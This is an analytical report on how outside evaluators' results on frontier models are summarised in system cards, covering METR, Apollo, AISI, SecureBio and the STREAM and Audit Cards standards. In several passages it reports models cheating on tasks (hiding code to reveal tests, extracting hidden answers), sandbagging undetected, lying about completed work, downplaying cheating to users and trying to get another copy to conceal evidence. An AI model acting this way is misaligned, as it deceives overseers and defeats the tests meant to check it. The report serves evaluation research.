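The other way is to ask users for copies of their chat history. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants donated ChatGPT records they had obtained under Article 15 of the GDPR, the European data protection law that gives people a right to their personal data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different study from the one by Chatterji and colleagues, analysed donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Donations let researchers relate conversations to who the users are, and examine in more detail the broad categories that companies publish. They are of little use for studying rare events. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a thousand typical donors would include, on average, fewer than one person showing signs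 of psychosis or mania in a given week.

Anthropic has tried a more direct form of access. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic collected the data with its privacy-preserving analysis tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results independently. Unlike published company reports, this let outsiders choose the questions. They still had to rely on Anthropic to draw the sample and run the tool correctly, because they could not check the aggregate results against the underlying conversations. Anthropic has invited other researchers to express interest in taking part in future.

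## METR's and Apollo's results in OpenAI's system cards

METR and Apollo Research test OpenAI's models before release. They depend on OpenAI for access and for information about how it trained the models, much as outside groups that study Claude's users depend on Anthropic for data. Their results usually appear both in the evaluator's own report and in a shorter passage in OpenAI's system card, and the two versions can leave quite different impressions.

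### How METR's GPT-5 results reached the card

METR had three weeks to test gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, before its release on 7 August 2025. According to the card, OpenAI gave METR the key background information it asked for and, in some assessments, the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working through a problem. METR had another model read 789 runs for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found no clear evidence of it. People who read some of the runs saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach in response. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

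METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and survive without human help. It expected this to remain true of slightly more capable successors. In November, METR relied on that expectation when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement.

METR could not learn everything it needed from tests. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" for OpenAI to answer. OpenAI replied, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and knew of no tools that would drastically improve the model's performance. These answers made METR more confident in its results, so its conclusions depend partly on what OpenAI told it. OpenAI summarised the answers in the system card.

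METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the release. Lucas Sato, commenting for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed what METR had cut from the public version of its full report: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. He also conceded that OpenAI's card was clearer than METR's report about which version of GPT-5 METR had tested.

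OpenAI even kept METR's criticism of the arrangement. METR argued that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to deal with it would already have passed, because the dangers it was looking for also arise when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals the weights.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The GPT-5 card gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes at a 50% success rate. METR estimates horizons much as it did for DeepSeek's models, by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks that people have also attempted. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. The model now gets six attempts at each task, for about 1,000 runs in total, and several people review any run in which it may have cheated.

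If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* the model's time horizon and *β* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of success on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success would be about 24 minutes.

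The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

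The whole process usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

### Cheating by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.4's time horizon was first estimated at roughly 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

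Fairly few runs can make that much difference. With the invented *β* of 0.6, a horizon of 13 hours implies success in 60% of attempts at eight-hour tasks, and a horizon of 6 hours implies 44%. Reviewers could therefore halve the estimate by rejecting a success in about one run in six at that length.

The lower figure better reflects what GPT-5.4 did in the test, but it may understate what the model could do. METR's standard method counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, even though the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

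For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, METR (2026) published the result of three different treatments.

| What to do with runs in which the model cheated | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

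The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in its usual harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR noted that how often a model cheats also depends on the harness's prompts and the wording of the task instructions.

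METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's own test therefore contributed less to answering the most important question than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation.

A one-line summary of this result would be misleading. The 11-hour time horizon was one of three estimates, and METR had doubts about all of them. Even the lowest was about five times GPT-5's, though METR had enlarged its set of tasks since measuring GPT-5. Sol also did not cheat more than every other model in all evaluations. On hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

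### What OpenAI kept from METR's reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, 13 days after METR's report. Its passage on METR is a single paragraph, much shorter than the one in the GPT-5 card.

| | GPT-5: OpenAI's card | GPT-5.6 Sol: METR's report | GPT-5.6 Sol: OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Background information and some reasoning traces | Raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's Codex harness, answers to a questionnaire | Mentions only test results and incident reports from OpenAI |
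| Time allowed | Three weeks | No information | No information |
| Version tested | gpt-5-thinking | The final version and a "railfree" one | "GPT-5.6 Sol" |
| Who reviewed the text | No information | OpenAI's communications and legal staff | No information, but OpenAI labels the text its own summary |
| Time horizon | About 2 h 15 min (65 min to 4 h 30 min) | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | No figure |
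| Main conclusion | Unlikely to greatly speed up AI research, sabotage it or copy itself | Would not enable fully automated AI research | Same as METR's |
| Main caveats | A more capable model could fake its results, and testing came late | No robust estimate, future models may hide misbehaviour, and this is not formal oversight | No robust estimate |

OpenAI kept METR's conclusion and the most important caveat about the measurement, and linked to METR's report. It also suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model more persistent. OpenAI marked this explanation as its own belief, but placed it in the middle of a passage about METR's findings, where a hurried reader could attribute it to METR.

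The most serious omission is METR's warning about later models. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents, because this suggested it would notice worse ones too. But METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

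Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does report AISI's finding that Sol often described its methods as cheating in its private reasoning but played them down, or didn't mention them, in messages to users. A reader of the whole card would therefore know that Sol could be misleading, but might still take a cleaner record in the next model as unambiguously good news. In September OpenAI reported that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, could underperform on purpose without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

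The card also leaves out the terms on which METR worked. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR asked the public not to rely on its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

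### Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would hide its abilities

Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. It tested whether GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, would underperform if it learned that a high score might lead developers to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. For comparison, Apollo also ran the test without that incentive.

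According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, it was the first OpenAI model to complete Apollo's sandbagging tasks without deliberately underperforming on any of them. It got everything right in both versions of one test, and in another it scored 99.6% when it had an incentive to score below 50%.

In the second test, however, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the incentive, and in none of those without it. Some of the reasoning called the task a sandbagging evaluation. The incentive apparently made the model suspect a test, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason.

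The two figures together are more reassuring than the 52% alone. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples in which the model showed no clear suspicion, it would still have answered about 99.2% of those correctly, so its good behaviour did not depend on suspicions that it wrote down. This test cannot rule out that it had suspicions it did not write down.

Apollo found that GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested in 22.1% of all samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. On one task the figure was 52%, which OpenAI quotes in its playbook without mentioning that it applies to a single task. It would therefore be misleading to say that GPT-5.5 knew it was being tested half the time. Saying only that the model does not hide its abilities would also mislead, because it omits the suspicion.

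Apollo also publishes very short summaries. Apollo Research's web page *Scheming research* lists its contributions to system cards. In the entry for GPT-5.5, Apollo reports only that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models. That is a fair statement of the overall conclusion, but it omits that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

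Two outside testers can also appear to contradict each other. METR found no clear evidence that GPT-5 sandbagged, yet Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes underperforming to avoid losing capabilities among its examples of the model's deception. Both findings can be right, because METR looked for sandbagging in the model's reasoning on software tasks, while Apollo gave the model a reason to underperform. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI put Apollo's results under the heading "Sandbagging", but its written summary does not describe that example and instead gives the overall rate of deceptive actions, about 4% for GPT-5 and 8% for o3.

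Those rates depend heavily on the set-up. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5 was under pressure to report false results, for example to keep an aircraft in service. It reported them 3.4% of the time when given a mild goal and 20.7% of the time when the instructions made the goal its only measure of success. OpenAI rightly tells readers not to expect such rates in ordinary use.

Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The 43% figure is almost twice the 22.1% in GPT-5.5's own card. Apollo may have used a different version of the model or a different mix of tests, but OpenAI does not explain the difference in its summary. Apollo warned that the fall to 16% was not clearly an improvement, since Sol might be just as aware and show it less. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the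 test's purpose in around 70% of samples.

### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

OpenAI drew on several of these cases in the playbook, which it published on 29 May 2026. Subject to security and confidentiality, OpenAI wants reports by outside evaluators to include:

- the claim, meaning whether the test compares systems, estimates how capable one is, or checks its safeguards;
- what the tasks involve;
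- the tested system, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money;
- how the evaluators elicited the result;
- how they checked for cheating, evaluation awareness, refusals and other problems, and what they did about confirmed cases.

Models often do better with a larger token budget because they can work for longer. When AISI raised the limit on its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens and treated the result as the most the model could do would have understated the danger. OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising at the highest limit as a lower bound.

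OpenAI had already followed this advice in its April card for GPT-5.5. It gave AISI's limits of 50 million tokens for short hacking tasks and 100 million for simulated networks, and said that performance kept improving up to those limits. The July card for GPT-5.6, published six weeks after the guidance, has no such figures in its summary of AISI's hacking tests. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, whereas the April card reported 1 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A different token limit or a new set of runs could explain the change, but readers can't tell which from the cards.

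The table compares three passages in the OpenAI card for GPT-5.6 with the main items in the guidance.

| Item | METR | Apollo | AISI's hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Cannot fully automate AI research | No substantially higher risk of scheming than earlier models | Can attack small, poorly defended networks |
| Tested system | Model name only | Model name only | Model name, with early access |
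| Harness | None named | None named | None named |
| Budget | None given | None given | Number of attempts on simulated networks, but no token limit |
| Validity checks | Cheating, without a rate | Evaluation awareness and sandbagging | Limits of the simulated networks, with cheating in a separate passage |

The claims are clear and the validity checks are reasonably good, but the passages give little detail on how the evaluators obtained the results. METR's own report describes the tested system and the harness better, although it also omits the token budget.

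OpenAI wrote the guidance for evaluators, so it does not specify how much of an outside report a developer should include in a system card. It also does not specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is most of what Apollo does.

### GPT-6.2 and its outside testers

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate headings for the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess each level of capability and for "additional informational assessments". This helps with the first item in the guidance, because readers can see which results OpenAI used for a rating.

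Two outside testers have published precise details of the system they tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of the model with different safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October and found that an early variant, with the external filters turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

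A one-line summary could also easily distort this result. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without filters rarely refused, but every variant with the full public safeguards refused throughout the assessment.

The British institute, AISI, published its results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after the card. It tested both Astra models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both solved it. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and it states in the abstract that the results do not reflect performance in public use.

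There is less outside evidence on AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), whereas GPT-5.6 had stayed below that level. METR had examined this risk for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, but in late November its list of evaluation reports had no entry for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2, so readers had no METR report to compare with the higher rating. METR may still publish one, since its reports can appear well after a release.

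### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI names its outside testers in the headings of its cards and summarises each tester's results separately. Anthropic has also published results from Apollo Research, some of them unflattering. Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied. Anthropic did not release that version, so the finding alone is weak evidence about the final model.

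Apollo's entry for Claude Opus 4.6 consists of a statement that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". A reader who saw only this line might suspect a dispute, a lack of time or a test that had stopped working.

Apollo's page lists no Google model. METR has measured the time horizons of Google's models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but lists no full evaluation report on any of them. Google may well use other testers, but these two organisations provide less for a reader to compare with a Google model card.

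### Why the summaries are short

OpenAI has good reasons to leave some things out. Its public description of GPT-5.6's safeguards summarizes an internal report containing details that could help attackers. It also keeps its scenarios for new kinds of biological weapon out of the card, though it has shared them with selected outsiders. METR accepts the need for confidentiality. It would rather receive sensitive technical information it cannot publish than not receive it, and it thinks developers can reasonably check reports for accidental leaks.

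Release dates also limit what a card can include. If an evaluator needs two weeks and gets the model three weeks before release, there is little time to investigate a surprising result or agree on a summary. Longer cards also take more work to read. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the latest card, Mowshowitz (2026) deliberately skipped material that looked as expected.

None of this explains why OpenAI left METR's three estimates out of the GPT-5.6 card, since METR had already published them. The estimates and their intervals would have fitted into two sentences. They show the result's uncertainty better than the word "robust" does, even if OpenAI could argue that people would quote the 11.3 hours and ignore the warning.

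The omission does not seem to be part of a general effort to hide bad news. In the same card, OpenAI reports that AISI found ways around the model's hacking safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more.

Fuller summaries of METR's and Apollo's results would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness could make tests less reliable if nobody addresses it, and a longer summary would not change that. METR argues that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems, an approach METR has tried at Anthropic.

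## Three 2025 model reports checked against a reporting standard

OpenAI's summaries of outside tests omit details that readers need to judge the results, and developers' accounts of their own tests often do too. In August 2025, researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and other organisations proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. The standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), lists 28 criteria for "model reports", meaning both model cards and system cards. Three of the researchers then scored reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against these criteria.

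### What STREAM requires

The criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would show an ability is present or absent, and a sample question and answer | A score means little unless the reader knows what it is evidence of |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, and how grading worked | The format can make a test much easier, and graders make mistakes |
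| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | A low score may come from refusals or a weak attempt |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | A small difference may be chance |
| Baseline | How human experts did, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no such comparison | A score of 60% might be better or worse than an expert's |
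| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for judgement, and any disagreements | Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the results |

In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer decides before testing that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because the questions are probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A reader who sees a score of 70% without this explanation can't tell whether the developer finds it alarming.

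Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report earns 1 point for meeting both, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. The required information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

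McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every STREAM criterion. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a perfect score would not mean that the model was safe or that the tests were good. It also does not fully cover uplift trials or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

### How the three reports scored

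In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed each score and voted on the few disagreements that remained. Only one person made the first assessment of Google's report. The three sent the results to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. They had all helped write STREAM. The reports predate the standard, so the companies could not have been following it.

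Some criteria are alternatives. For example, one set applies if people graded the answers and another if a model did. At most 23 criteria can apply to a single test.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Parts of LAB-Bench (biology research tasks) | 11 of 23 |
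| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests | 5 of 19 |

The figures for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from the highest-scoring test in each report. Google's report clearly scored below the other two, but the figures don't justify ranking OpenAI above Anthropic. By STREAM's rules, OpenAI's open-ended test should have had 23 applicable criteria and Anthropic's multiple-choice test 20, so the two totals may have been swapped.

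Each report had strengths that the others lacked. OpenAI explained clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended answers. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology results.

Taking the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, Reed and colleagues found that 8 of the 23 were fully met, 8 were partly met and 7 were not met at all. A report combining the best passages from all three would therefore still have fallen short on 15 criteria. Reed and colleagues singled out three of the unmet ones:

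- **A sample question.** Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether these required recalling facts or planning a procedure. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of a sample, as OpenAI had done in a 2024 study.
- **Full details of elicitation.** Companies may fear helping attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest letting an independent party see the details and confirm publicly that the work followed good practice.
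- **Results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic's thresholds applied to single tests, and its report did not explain how several results together would raise the overall risk level.

The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Meta gave minimal details of its cybersecurity tests of Llama 4 and no quantitative results.

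### One virology test on the checklist

All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. The table compares their reports on six of STREAM's items.

| Item | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Choose one answer | Choose every correct answer | Choose one answer |
| Labelled confidence interval | No | No | Yes |
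| Human experts' score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample question | No | No | No |
| Full elicitation details | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the overall conclusion | No | No | No |

The answer format strongly affects the chance of guessing correctly. On a hypothetical question with five options, a random guess has a 20% chance of being right if exactly one option is correct. If one or more options may be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and the chance falls to about 3%.

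OpenAI stated that it had used the easier format, in which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader could conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released the report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it, but it could have added a sentence warning readers about the effect of the format.

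Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's chart and found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This makes the results look considerably more serious. But the virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they were scored on a harder format than Gemini was. Reed and colleagues mention this mismatch in a caption.

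### Do the results support the safety claims?

Before STREAM existed, Stein-Perlman (2025) made a broader complaint about the same three companies in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 9 June. The post argues that the companies reported strong results and then declared the models safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

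OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the top of the scale on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why it considered this on the cusp rather than past it. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help people through the main bottlenecks, but it published biology results only from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, unlike Opus 4, was below its level of concern, but mostly did not say which tests it based this judgment on.

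Stein-Perlman also argued that companies' tests failed to draw out their models' full abilities. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an earlier version of Claude Sonnet, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Google first reported 0.15 on its only test of AI research and later, after allowing several attempts, about 0.72. When outsiders repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. These examples show that large errors occur, but not how often. Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking them, since the public information does not allow a systematic analysis.

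The companies' reports included some information on elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic and OpenAI both tested versions of their models without safety training, which avoids mistaking a refusal for inability. Neither mentioned training a model further for a particular task, although a determined user of an open model could do so.

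One commenter on the post defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that current tests require little long-term memory or continuous learning and therefore exaggerate how useful a model is in practice. But another wrote that companies were plainly underestimating their models' hacking ability, citing previously unknown software flaws that Sonnet 4 had already found for the commenter's team. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered and did not expect test results to change companies' decisions much.

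Four days later, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research organisation Epoch AI gave a more detailed answer in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They reviewed eight companies and agreed that many of the tests were opaque, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4. Poor results on an easy benchmark are reassuring, but good results are ambiguous, and a company that cannot rule out a danger has reason to take precautions. This reasoning supports Anthropic's decision more than it supports OpenAI and Google, which had used ambiguous results to conclude that their models were still below the level of concern.

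Ho and Berg also show that good reporting is not enough. ProtocolQA was one of the better-documented tests in Reed and colleagues' comparison, but its designers made it by inserting errors into public protocols, so somebody planning an attack could look up the correct versions. Ho and Berg find the virology test much more informative because its questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find online.

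The need for secrecy partly excuses the missing details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing the main findings, public benchmark results and a study's limitations, while sharing in-depth methods and fully specified threat models only within trusted networks. Some of the details STREAM requires could belong in the restricted group. Ho and Berg accept the concern but doubt that it explains every omission, since companies also leave out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores.

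Later evidence supported the companies' conclusions more than their reasoning. The large laboratory trial of summer 2025 found no significant benefit for novices, though it was too small to rule one out. No company could have cited it that spring, but it fits the view that models can beat experts on written tests without helping novices much in a laboratory.

By August the companies had changed their argument. Stein-Perlman observed in a follow-up that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. A company that concedes this no longer needs benchmarks to show that its model is harmless. Readers instead need to know whether its safeguards work, which STREAM barely addresses.

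### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a model card until mid-April, and that card contained little about safety. A longer version at the end of April included results from specific tests, more than a month after the public got access. Reed and colleagues scored the version of the card dated 27 June.

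In the longer version, Google mentioned external testers but did not name them. At the end of August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The letter accused Google of breaking safety commitments it made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The lawmakers objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say whether governments had taken part in testing.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It told TIME that Apollo Research was also among the testers, and that the institute had received the model only after its release in March. Google had earlier told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental, and that it had already tested the model's safety. It may well have done so, but people using the model had no published results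 to consult, whether or not the release was labeled experimental.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, two days before it published the one for o3. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate card. This argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks if a company has already assessed a more capable model, but it is weaker for other kinds of harm. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released later that month, also had no card, and its faults were unrelated to whether it was a frontier model.

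Scoring against STREAM would not have revealed either problem. One criterion covers how long a company's staff had to consider the results before release, but none covers how soon the public gets the report, and the standard can only be applied to cards that exist.

### Who did the testing

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the kind of question that Google left open. It proposes that every evaluation report describe its auditors and the conditions they worked under, either in a separate document or within the system card. It also proposes that auditors justify their methods and state their assumptions and limits.

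Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems to see how far existing practice fell short. The reports dated from 2023 to 2025 and were written by developers, government institutes and independent groups. A score of 0 means no information, 1 minimal information and 2 a thorough account. An evaluator who reported having had no outside review and explained why could still get a 2.

| Feature | What to report | Average score |
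|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What they tested and why, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | How the test worked and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks, a way to submit corrections, a plain summary | 1.10 |

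Evaluators described their tests much better than the circumstances in which they ran them. Only 3 of the 20 reports included any information on how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and most of it was about people recruited for human comparisons. Seven included some information on access and resources. None explained what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

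The average score for review makes the reports look better than they are, because it includes easy items such as a summary and definitions. Only six reports mentioned a review of any kind. The scores are also coarse, and the sample is small. Google's four documents had averages from 0.56 to 1.44, so knowing which company published a report doesn't reliably indicate how thorough it is.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. Several said they judged evaluators informally, by reputation and past work. The researchers also heard that policymakers have little time for these reports and tend to read them for the main points. This makes the missing context more serious, because a busy official is unlikely to investigate who paid for a test.

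Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and companies' own policies. Only 8 required or recommended reporting on the integrity of the process, and only 2 on auditors' access and resources.

### Cards in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating the comparison. Nobody appears to have published a full STREAM score for a 2026 model card, so the evidence of improvement is piecemeal.

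In its own report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio stated that it had tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026 with biological content filtering turned off. The model exceeded all the human expert scores on SecureBio's question-based tests. The report gives readers the dates, the state of the filters and a human comparison, which STREAM or Audit Cards call for. Under STREAM's single-document rule, however, OpenAI would get credit only for what it reproduced in its own model card.

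SecureBio has also published the principles it follows in every assessment. They cover independence and transparency, and build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Publishing such principles partly addresses Staufer and colleagues' complaint about integrity, but they are SecureBio's own description of how it works.

Reporting on elicitation still looks weak in at least one recent card. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card omits the harnesses and token limits for some tests. Those tests are outside STREAM's subject, but a biology benchmark reported with the same omissions would not get full marks.

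OpenAI has kept some of its tests from 2025. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, includes the open-ended ProtocolQA test that it also used for o3. Reusing a test lets readers compare successive models, as long as scores are not already near the top.

Companies' thresholds also remain a problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI for its external testing. But it urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. In 2025 Anthropic had at least published numbers for individual benchmarks, but it did not explain how they combined. A purely qualitative threshold makes it harder for readers to tell which result would have changed the decision.

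A working group set up by the Nuclear Threat Initiative is now trying to make biology evaluations comparable between organisations and countries. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the group separates what an evaluation examines, such as a bare model or a set of safeguards, from what the findings can establish. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators similarly begins with the claim a test is meant to support. STREAM had left readers to judge how well a test's results support such a claim.

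## METR's assessment inside Anthropic and the evidence it could not publish

STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an independent body sees them and vouches for the work. METR played a similar role at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR access that METR called unprecedented, but then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

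### Eleven weeks at the company

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are improving. The other reviews part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment by the news site Bot Mutiny, says the work ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff contributed the equivalent of two and a half people full time, or about 28 person-weeks, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, as in its other evaluations, and it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

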